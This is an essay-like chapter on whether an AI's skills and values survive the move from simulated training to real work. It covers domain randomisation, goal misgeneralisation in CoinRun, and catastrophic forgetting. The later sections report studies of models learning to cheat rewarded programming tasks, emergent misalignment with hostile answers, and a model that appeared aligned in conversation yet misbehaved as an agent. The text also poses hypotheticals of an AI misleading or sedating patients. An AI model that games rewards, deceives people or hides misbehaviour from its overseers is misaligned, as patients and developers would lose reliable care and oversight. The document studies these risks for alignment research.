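A common remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers train the robot in many simulated worlds that differ at random, in the hope that the real world will seem like one more of them. Let λ be the settings of one world, such as its friction, the weight of the load and the delay in the motors, and let *P* be the distribution from which the engineers draw those settings. A policy π is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. Training looks for the policy that maximises

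*J*(π) = E over λ ~ *P* of [ E over π, λ of ( Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ ) ].

The inner part is the total reward the robot can expect in one world, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ discounts later rewards. The outer part averages this over all the worlds. If the hospital AI had to lift patients, its makers might not know the friction between skin and sheets, so they would vary it widely in simulation and reward lifts that worked on average. However, a policy that has to work in all these worlds tends to be overcautious.

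In system identification, engineers measure the real machine and tune λ until the simulator matches its behavior. In online adaptation, the robot estimates the important features of λ as it moves and adjusts immediately. In real-world fine-tuning, engineers continue training on real experience. The robot falls and breaks parts in the process, and the new training may overwrite earlier learning.

### Four landmarks

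In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate geometric objects on a table from a single camera image. The training images were deliberately unrealistic, with random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting and up to ten other objects on the table. The average error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation and about 1.5 cm on real photographs. A robot using two of the most reliable networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Without the other objects in the training images, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

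Two years later, OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that automatically set the range of simulated worlds. It started with a single world, then repeatedly moved one property to the edge of its current range and tested the hand there. The program widened the range if the hand did well and narrowed it if the hand did badly.

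The team measured the effect on an easier task, turning a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. A policy trained on ranges that people had chosen averaged 42.5 turns in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The best policy, which had much more training and the widest ranges, averaged 46.7 and 32.0. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials, but the first two policies scored about the same in simulation, and one made nearly five times as many turns in reality. AI designs that score about the same in a simbox could likewise perform very differently in the real world.

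Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used online adaptation to make a four-legged robot walk. During simulated training, the controller received a summary of the physics around it in eight numbers. A second network learned to estimate those numbers from half a second of the robot's own movement, since a leg that slips or carries a load moves differently from the way the controller commanded. On the real robot, the estimate changed ten times a second while the weights of both networks stayed fixed. The team compared several methods in simulated worlds with a wider range of physics than in training:

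| How the controller dealt with the physics | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Received the correct eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Estimated the eight numbers from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4% |
| Estimated friction, weight and other properties directly | 56.5% |
| No adaptation | 52.1% |
| Searched for good values by trial and error | 41.7% |

The physics kept changing during each run, which put the slow trial-and-error search at a disadvantage. Outdoors, the real robot walked on sand and mud without failing and got down a flight of steps in 70% of attempts, though its training had included no stairs.

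The drone Swift relied on a more accurate simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, flew it around the real track and recorded where its cameras and flight dynamics differed from the simulation. They then added those errors to the simulator and trained Swift further there. Swift went on to race three human champions, winning 5 of 9 races against one, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. It still depended on the track looking much as it had in training, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, which the human pilots could often do.

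### Results from 2026

Recent work has reduced the gap considerably on some tasks. *DexSim2Real* (2026) describes a system that uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to guide the randomisation. It succeeded in 78.2% of real attempts on average over six tasks for robot hands, without any real demonstrations. On two of the tasks, the losses between simulation and reality were as follows:

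| Training method | Pick and place: simulated | Pick and place: real | Stacking: simulated | Stacking: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 94.1% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 65.1% |
| *DexSim2Real* | 96.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |

Simulated experience can train robots better than real experience because engineers can produce much more of it. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot that had to walk to objects and handle them succeeded 46.7% of the time after training on 100 real demonstrations per task. It succeeded 43.3% of the time with 100 simulated demonstrations and 66.7% with 800. When the researchers changed the robot's starting place, the table's position or the objects, the success rate was 69% after simulated training that covered more situations and 23% after training on the real demonstrations.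 *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports a similar advantage for simulated training across 120 real-world trials per policy. In one comparison of two policies with identical architectures, the one trained on simulated data did significantly better.

Other tasks remain hard. The best of five policies in *AffordSim* (2026) succeeded in only 25% of real attempts, with success rates ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. The policies ranked in much the same order in simulation, so the failures came from the difficulty of the tasks as well as the move to reality.

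Some engineers now also train robots inside learned world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next and can replace a hand-built simulator. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review the field and conclude that such models help with training and planning. They also judge that researchers have shown what robots can feasibly do under limited conditions, but not yet that robots can work reliably in the open world without supervision.

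An AI released from the village would therefore probably arrive with useful but imperfect physical skills.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on goals uses a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

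Such an agent still often gets the coin, since even one that ignores coins will sometimes run into them. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The normally trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, possibly because it was better at staying alive. Anyone who judged the agent by its score would have thought it wanted the coin at least somewhat. The same problem arises in the village if helping people usually coincides with something else the AI wants.

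Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent was pursuing some goal or if it was following a rule that served no goal. They call it goal misgeneralisation when the first explanation is more probable and the agent still earns little reward. In a small grid, an agent that walked straight to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal. The probability was 6.7% for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place.

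Other games produced different mistakes:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests with keys had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

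In CoinRun, a single agent also learned two different wrong goals. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave the highest value to standing beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials. If a brain-like AI had a similar division, correcting what it valued might not immediately correct what it did.

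The agents could not tell from their training that the coin mattered and the right-hand end did not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the AI may learn to predict what a human engineer would say, and the difference appears only when code fools the engineer.

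### How much variation it takes

Varying the coin's position largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over only the last fifth of each level taught agents to find a coin anywhere. The maze required more variation, since the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

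Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variation may not be enough. Scale the rewards so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which the right goal and a substitute, or proxy, call for different behaviour. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

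loss in average reward ≤ α.

Suppose training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass.

In the village, a patient might feel relief without recovering on only one day in a thousand, when somebody gives them a drug that hides a serious illness. An AI that wanted only relief would lose at most 0.1% of the possible reward. If its makers trained it to within 1% of the best score, they could not expect the training to remove that goal.

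The same team then tested domain randomisation on three maze games. In two of them, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the real goal. In the third, 1% was enough. So the method roboticists use to make skills transfer can also make goals transfer, but only if enough of the random worlds distinguish the real goal from its proxies.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried looking for those worlds deliberately, using regret, the difference between the best reward an agent could have earned in a level and the reward it earned. A second program searches for levels with high regret, such as those where the agent runs to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere, and trains the agent on them more often. The most capable version worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, the smallest share above zero that they tested.

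That version calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in a simulated village. A version that had to estimate it from experience did worse than ordinary domain randomisation in the game with keys and chests. Both versions also need a reward signal that is correct in the rare cases. If the village's reward signal rewards relief even when a drug is hiding an illness, the AI's regret for that day is zero and nothing prompts the program to replay it.

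### Goals from an earlier stage of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the rewarded goal changes, which is closer to leaving the village for the hospital. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of each agent on a second shape. They gave all 108 agents choices between pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs they held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

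After training on the second goal, the agents still tended to like features of the first, even when those features had no part in the second stage. A feature that appeared in both stages became more attractive, and it made the agents learn less about whatever was new in the second goal.

In Brown and Young's model, training adjusts the values of features until the current goal is worth enough to pursue. Training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another, which they call feature confusion. In a simplified version without that confusion, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the sum reaches 1. An agent trained on a red cross ends up valuing red at 0.5 and crosses at 0.5. If it then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 0.5, so red and ring each rise by 0.25. Its values are now:

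| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| If it had trained only on a red ring | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

This agent would prefer a red cross worth 1.25, its childhood goal, to a red ring worth 1.00. It never encountered a cross in the second stage, so nothing there gave it a reason to stop liking them. An untested value has similar protection in Byrnes's account, though training on rings could still change the value of crosses in the full model.

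The results come from simple agents in mazes, and the researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. A model that left out the order of the stages fitted the agents' choices nearly as well as the researchers' own model, so whether an agent had learned a goal mattered more than whether it had learned that goal first. A model based only on the last stage fitted worse, which suggests that earlier training still influenced these agents' choices.

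### Why reality might correct skills and leave goals alone

Some people worry that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its goals. Physical failures such as a fall or a dropped patient have immediate consequences, and Kumar's team could detect a slip from half a second of movement. A robot that walks competently to the wrong room gets no such signal, because nothing has gone wrong physically.

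A better understanding of the world may even make an agent's behavior worse if its goals are wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of what its actions will do and another of how good the results are. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent, but if the second is wrong, the agent becomes better at bringing about the wrong results.

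An AI also has more reason to correct its skills than its goals. Almost any goal would give it a reason to stop dropping patients. Even an AI that wants to keep all its patients sedated has that reason, but its own goal gives it no reason to stop wanting them sedated.

*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and reads too much into studies such as CoinRun, treating them as the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously. The agents adopted a goal that earned full reward in every training level, and the designers had removed everything that would have distinguished it from the intended one.

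Skills fail in the same way when training does not vary the relevant feature. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network without randomisation to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Its average error was about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality. Much like the CoinRun agent, the first network had learned to rely on something that was true only in its simulated world.

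A similar comparison applies to choosing a target. Tobin's team gave the objects random colours in every image, so only shape and size could identify the right one. The robot later picked it out from real objects of the same colour. Langosco's maze agent had seen only yellow lines, and it went to a gem of that colour. The apparent difference between skills and goals comes partly from what the researchers chose to vary.

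But varying the right things in training is probably harder for goals than for skills. An engineer can list friction, weight and motor delay before training begins, but it is much less obvious which substitute goals an agent might adopt. Langosco's agent preferred colour to shape, while Brown and Young's agents usually preferred shape, even though both teams used similar networks and mazes. A skill that depends on the wrong feature also tends to fail in the first real trial, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can score perfectly for years.

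### What robots leave out

Robots are weak evidence about whether values would survive the move to the real world, because their goals are mostly tasks that engineers set. The four-legged robot earned reward for moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalties for jerky or wasteful movement. When the penalties were too strong at the start of training, it learned to stand still, so the engineers introduced them gradually.

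A robot's success rate also measures skill and goal together. A trial counts as a failure whether the robot drops the banana or puts it neatly on the wrong plate. High success rates show that a task learned in simulation can transfer to reality, but they do not show that a motive can transfer too.

Swift shows that a goal can transfer from simulation and still be slightly wrong. Its makers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for getting around the track quickly. It could not perceive its opponent, so it kept taking risks when it was already ahead, and more accurate physics in the simulation would not have changed that. The human pilots could slow down when they were ahead to avoid a crash.

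More importantly for a brain-like AI, the CoinRun agents did not learn from reward during the test, so missing the coin did not change their behavior. A brain-like AI would keep its reward function in the real world and go on learning from it. If it were rewarded only for coins, running to an empty corner would repeatedly bring less reward than it expected, and by Byrnes's account it should stop wanting to go there. The real world would then correct its goal much as it corrects its balance.

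The correction would usually be slower. A fall reduces reward within a second, but a patient who received the wrong advice may show no harm for months or may never come back. As with any learned value, the correction might never happen if the AI avoids the situations that would provide it or takes an irreversible action early on.

Reality also cannot correct the reward function itself. Physics determines whether a lift succeeds, but the AI's code determines whether the result counts as good, even when a patient has been needlessly sedated. For a continual learner, this is the main asymmetry between skills and goals.

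The agent in the 2023 CoinRun study kept learning on the new levels without any information about reward, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. If an AI can notice that two things it had always seen together no longer appear together, it might look for the one its makers meant it to pursue, or ask them. That would prevent some mistakes before they do any harm.

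### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would give skills and goals the same amount of varied training and the same chance to recover. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water to whichever of two people asks for it. In most of its simulated training, the floor has ordinary friction and the person who asks sits on the right. The floor is slippery in a share α of the training worlds, and the person on the left asks in an equal share.

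Researchers would then move the robot to a real room with a slippery floor, where each person asks half the time. They could measure skill by how often it delivered a full cup to anybody, and the goal by the share of full cups that went to the person who had asked. A robot that always went to the right would choose the wrong person half the time, so to make the two changes equally severe, they would choose a floor on which a robot that had never practised on slippery floors would spill half its cups.

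Researchers would run the test with the robot's weights frozen, then with learning but no reward, and then with learning and the original reward function. Each time, they would count how many deliveries the skill and the goal each took to recover. They would repeat this for several values of α and train several robots separately for each condition, so that one unusual robot would not determine the conclusion.

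Researchers would also need many trials. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests how well GPT-6 Astra controls robots, uses the same criteria for success in simulation and in reality, but gives the model only three trials per task in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 290 trials in each setting.

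If skill and goal fell by the same amount while the weights were frozen, the difference between them in published studies would probably come from what researchers chose to vary. If the goal then recovered as quickly as the skill once the reward was switched on, developers of a brain-like AI could worry less about releasing it with a slightly wrong goal.

The researchers should then repeat the test with a flawed reward function that gives reward whenever the robot's camera detects a smile. In simulation, only the person who had asked for water would smile when given it. In the real room, the other person would smile at any free drink, while the one who had asked would be too thirsty to smile until they had finished drinking. If the argument for an asymmetry is right, the robot should spill less water over time but take more of it to the wrong person.

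## Whether learning in the real world erases earlier values

An AI could leave the village with good values and lose them at the hospital even if nothing there discouraged them. In a neural network, learning something new can damage what was learned earlier because both depend on the same weights. If a brain-like AI had this weakness, a year of learning drug doses might erase its concern for patients.

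### How new learning damages old

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one. Once the network got them all right, they trained it on the 17 equivalent sums with two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15. People forget much more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and forgot these pairs only slowly as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

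The network stores all its sums in the same weights. Each training step adjusts every weight to reduce the error on the current examples. While the network practises the twos, its error on the ones isn't counted, so training can change weights that both need without correcting for the effect on the ones. Mixing old sums with new sums prevents this because both errors then count. But an AI that works in a hospital stops practising much of what it did in the village.

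### Protecting the weights that matter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, borrowed a defence from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way through later learning, and if researchers selectively erase the changes, the mouse loses the skill. Elastic weight consolidation imitates this by tying each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, which is stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. The network then minimises

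*L*(θ) = *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ(θ) + Σ ½λ*F*ᵢ(θᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²,

where *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the error on the new task, *a*ᵢ is the old value of weight *i*, λ sets how much the old task counts overall, and *F*ᵢ measures how much that weight mattered. *F*ᵢ comes from the Fisher information. As *Continual Learning* (2020) writes it, it is the average, over the old task's data, of the squared sensitivity of the network's log-probabilities to that weight.

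Take a single weight whose old value is 0, and a new task whose loss, ½(θ − 1)², is lowest at 1. With the protection added, the network minimises ½(θ − 1)² + ½λ*F*θ². Setting the slope to zero gives θ − 1 + λ*F*θ = 0, so the weight moves to

θ = 1/(1 + λ*F*).

With λ = 1, it moves only 0.09 if *F* = 10, but 0.91 if *F* = 0.1.

Because *F* is an average, it depends on how often the weight was needed as well as how much it mattered when it was. Suppose a weight affects only what the AI does when it could gain by lying, and its squared sensitivity is 10 in those moments and zero otherwise. If every example in the village data were such a moment, *F* would be 10. If only one in a hundred were, *F* would be 0.1 and the weight would move ten times as far. Developers usually estimate *F* from a sample, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found 200 examples sufficient for its image tasks.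 If only one village example in a thousand involved a chance to gain by lying, a random sample of 200 would miss all such examples 82% of the time. The estimate of *F* would then be zero and the weight would be unprotected.

The values that makers most want to keep are often ones that an AI rarely has to act on, such as refusing a bribe. They could add more such situations to the sample, but only for values they had thought of in advance, much as Balogh had to specify what the protected updates should preserve. The method would protect bad habits from the village equally well. Protected weights can also still move. If the hospital's loss were a hundred times as large, at 50(θ − 1)², even the weight with *F* = 10 would move 0.91.

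Kirkpatrick's team tested the method by training one network on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time. Each game could add at most 1 point to the network's total, which it earned by reaching human level. Without protection, the total stayed below 1 because learning each new game damaged performance on the others. With protection, the network learned to play several games. In a separate test on images of digits, protecting every weight equally preserved much of the network's performance on the old task, but the weights could not change enough to learn the new one.

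### Learning from one's own behaviour

How much a network forgets also depends on where its lessons come from. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else has supplied. Reinforcement learning uses answers the model produces itself, which is closer to how a brain-like AI would learn. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained language models on one task at a time by each method, then measured the average accuracy they lost on other tasks, including two tests of safe behaviour. Some of the results, in percentage points:

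| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic game | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh answers to train on before each pass through the data, so the benefit seems to come from learning from its own behaviour. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning caused negligible forgetting of how to follow instructions. But the advantage may depend on old and new behaviour forming separate clusters. In a simple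 mathematical model with only one cluster, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation. They found that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers on the new task have moved from the answers it used to give. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

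KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) is the old probability of answer *y* and *q*(*y*) is the new one. If the AI used to tell the truth 90% of the time and now does so 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.037. If it now does so 50% of the time, the divergence is ten times larger. In a small experiment with images, this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The change in the weights, weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for only 58%. With language models the divergence accounted for 71%.

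When a new task can be done in many ways, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. An honest AI rewarded for calming patients would therefore probably stay honest if the truth calmed them as well as a comforting lie. But if only the lie earned reward, even the nearest successful behaviour would be lying. A brain-like AI would also learn by watching its coworkers, and Chen and colleagues expect learning from other agents' experience to preserve less of what was learned earlier than learning from one's own.

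Models can also forget a good deal during reinforcement learning when the task never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained models on a fixed set of problems and tracked each problem separately. As a model improves, different problems start to provide a learning signal and it produces different answers, so its training data in effect keep changing. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 28.2 percentage points in mathematics if each problem is counted at its best point during training, but it had lost 17.5 of those points by the end, leaving a net gain of 10.7. Similarly, a hospital that tracked only average patient satisfaction could miss that its AI had stopped being kind to one small group.

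### When harmless training weakens a value

Most of these experiments measured abilities, but Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested something more like a value. They took a small Llama model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals, then fine-tuned one copy on ordinary helpful answers and another on programming, using 5,000 examples for each. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 60.2% on English questions about animal welfare. The programming copy scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change, but the copy trained on helpful answers fell to 35.7%, although nothing in its training was meant to discourage compassion.

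Their explanation is that helpful conversation uses mostly the same parts of the network as compassion, while programming uses others. If that were also true of a brain-like AI, learning the hospital's billing system would barely change its concern for patients, but learning a new bedside manner might change it a lot. This matters because, after release, an AI would have the most to learn about the people it cares about.

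Reinforcement learning did not protect compassion in this experiment. The original model scored about 44% on the full multilingual question set, estimated from its separate results in English and other languages. After reinforcement learning, it scored 30.3% when trained on programming and 15.4% when trained on helpfulness. The two methods used different data and rewards, so they are not directly comparable, and a single AI judge scored all the answers. Still, these scores suggest that results about arithmetic may not carry over to values.

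In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), researchers trained an open model to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it in programming environments that rewarded cheating, and it learned to cheat. Rewarding it for following the constitution at the same time did not reduce the cheating, and including reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference. The early training lasted better on short written tasks unlike those environments, where the model still cheated less than one that had never learned the constitution.

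### A narrow lesson with broad effects

New learning can also change an AI's character in ways unrelated to the subject taught. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so it must have depended on the apparent reason for writing the code.

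The strength of emergent misalignment varies a good deal. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect differs between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which answers will be misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes the effect from a simple weakening of safety training and notes that researchers still disagree about why training on such narrow data changes behaviour so broadly.

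The training may strengthen a character the model could already play. The study of the persona subspace found a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment. This is good evidence that the model could play the bad character before fine-tuning. But language models learn many characters by imitating people's writing, and a brain-like AI might have fewer. An AI raised among villagers would still have watched some of them bully and lie. If the hospital rewarded it for one small deceit, it might also start to copy the bullies' other behaviour.

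The better character may also survive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data lowered a model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty in the original model, and the score rose to 79.4%. The model had evidently kept its internal representation of honesty, but this doesn't show that it still had any tendency to act on that representation without the intervention.

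Behaviour can also stay the same while the disposition behind it changes. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then asked it about other topics. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour became steadily worse as the share rose. A hospital that tested its AI only when the AI had time to reason could miss this change, and discover it only in an emergency, when the AI had to answer without reasoning first.

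### How memory changes the picture

Brains have more than one memory system, so a new lesson doesn't rewrite everything learned before. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly and replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly and can therefore add new things alongside old ones. French suggests this is why people forget gradually. But *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found that learning a second movement task could undo the first under some conditions. An AI that copied the brain's learning system would presumably copy this arrangement too, so the network that lost its sums is a poor guide to what would happen at the hospital.

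Replay also works in language models. When Shen and colleagues mixed a model's earlier successes into its training, its score on the mathematics problems dropped by 4.5 points instead of 17.5. Makers could save the AI's memories of the village and replay them for the rest of its working life. But this would only slow or soften revaluation, because the AI's experiences in the hospital would still affect its values.

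The opposite danger is that networks trained for a long time on changing data can lose plasticity, meaning they become less able to learn anything new. Such an AI might keep its village values but would be no use as a doctor. Shen and colleagues saw a related failure on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary reinforcement learning stopped improving within about 150 steps and ended at 31.8%, while replay reached 58.6%. The model had forgotten how to solve some puzzles so completely that it never produced a correct answer by chance, so it never received the reward that would have taught it again. Similarly, a reward function can restore kind behavior that an AI has lost only if the AI still occasionally tries it.

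Memory also determines whether a longer childhood would help. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must choose between completing a task and keeping to a rule of conduct. It counts how often each choice has paid. Suppose it has met a situation *H* times among people who rewarded only the rule, and then meets it *n* times where only the task counts. Starting from an even guess, its chance of breaking the rule is

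(1 + *n*)/(2 + *H* + *n*),

which reaches one half when *n* = *H*. A learner with limited memory instead moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, as in the simplest version of Byrnes's account of revaluation. With a fraction of one tenth, their results are:

| Memory | Experiences of the rule in childhood | Later experiences until it breaks the rule half the time | Later experiences until a first violation is more likely than not |
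|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Limited | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Limited | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Once the values of an AI with limited memory had settled in the village, another ten years there would add nothing. For an AI that counted all its experience, the extra years would help in proportion, but the first violation would still come early. If a hundred copies of the agent with 1,000 childhood experiences worked at once, at least one would probably break the rule by the fourth time they all faced the situation. Brennan and colleagues point out that limited memory has an advantage in a changing world, because old experience may no longer apply. The makers of a brain-like AI would want it to adapt to new medicine but keep its concern for patients.

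### Responses that come back

An AI may still hold a value that has disappeared from its behaviour. In animals, a learned response weakens when it stops bringing a reward, which psychologists call extinction. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, argues that extinction doesn't erase the original learning. The animal also learns to hold the response back, and this second lesson is tied to the place where the animal learned it.

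The evidence is an effect called renewal. *SSCC TD* describes an experiment by Bouton and Peck in which animals heard a tone followed by food 40 times in one setting. They then heard it 28 times without food, some in the same setting and others in a different one. When the animals that had stopped responding in the second setting returned to the first, they started responding to the tone again. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* found the same in rats trained with alcohol or sugar. Leaving the place where the rats had unlearned the response did not reliably bring it back. Rats that had learned and unlearned it in one place did not resume it in a new one, and when the places for learning, unlearning and testing all differed, only some did.

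In people, renewal matters mainly because of relapse. *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses* notes that renewal is relevant to treatments that rely on extinction, since a craving that has faded at the clinic may return at home. Treatment might be able to reduce the effect. In *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake*, rats recovered less of their response to a cue if researchers had extinguished that cue together with another one.

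A lever press is much simpler than a value, but the same pattern in an AI would mislead its makers in two ways. Suppose the AI learned in the simulated village to frighten people who annoyed it, and training at the hospital removed the habit. The habit might return when the AI moved to a rural clinic that resembled the village. Or suppose the AI had spent a year telling patients half-truths, and its makers put it back in the village to check its honesty. It might tell the truth there, then resume misleading patients when it returned to work.

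Something similar has already happened with language models. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat in programming tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on conversations made it look aligned in conversation, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

### Telling the explanations apart

If an AI stops being honest with patients, its makers need to know why. In overwriting, unrelated learning has changed the weights that honesty depended on. In suppression, the AI has learned to hold honesty back at the hospital but keeps what it learned in the village. In revaluation, the AI has told the truth at the hospital and found it less rewarding than before. More practice would repair overwriting, but revaluation would keep recurring until somebody changed the reward function or the hospital.

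Developers could tell which it was by saving the AI on the day of its release and giving one copy a normal year at the hospital. A second copy would do the same work, except that other staff would handle every conversation in which honesty might be costly. Developers would then freeze both copies, so that the test itself taught them nothing, and compare them:

| Test | Overwriting | Suppression | Revaluation |
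|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy, which never had to give bad news, at the hospital | Less honest too | Still honest | Still honest |
| First copy, back in the village | Still less honest | Honest again | Still less honest |

How quickly something is relearned shows how completely it was overwritten. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly, and others that had kept almost nothing. Rats can show either pattern. Some learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time. Others that had learned both delays together at the start could later switch quickly between them. For a brain-like AI, this favours mixing village and hospital situations throughout childhood instead of saving the hospital for the end.

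Seawell and colleagues did not report a relearning test, so it is unclear whether their model lost its compassion or only stopped expressing it. They could find out by training it on the compassion texts again, and training an ordinary Llama model that had learned only to be helpful on the same texts. If their model regained its compassion with far fewer texts than the ordinary model needed to learn it, much of the original value was still there.

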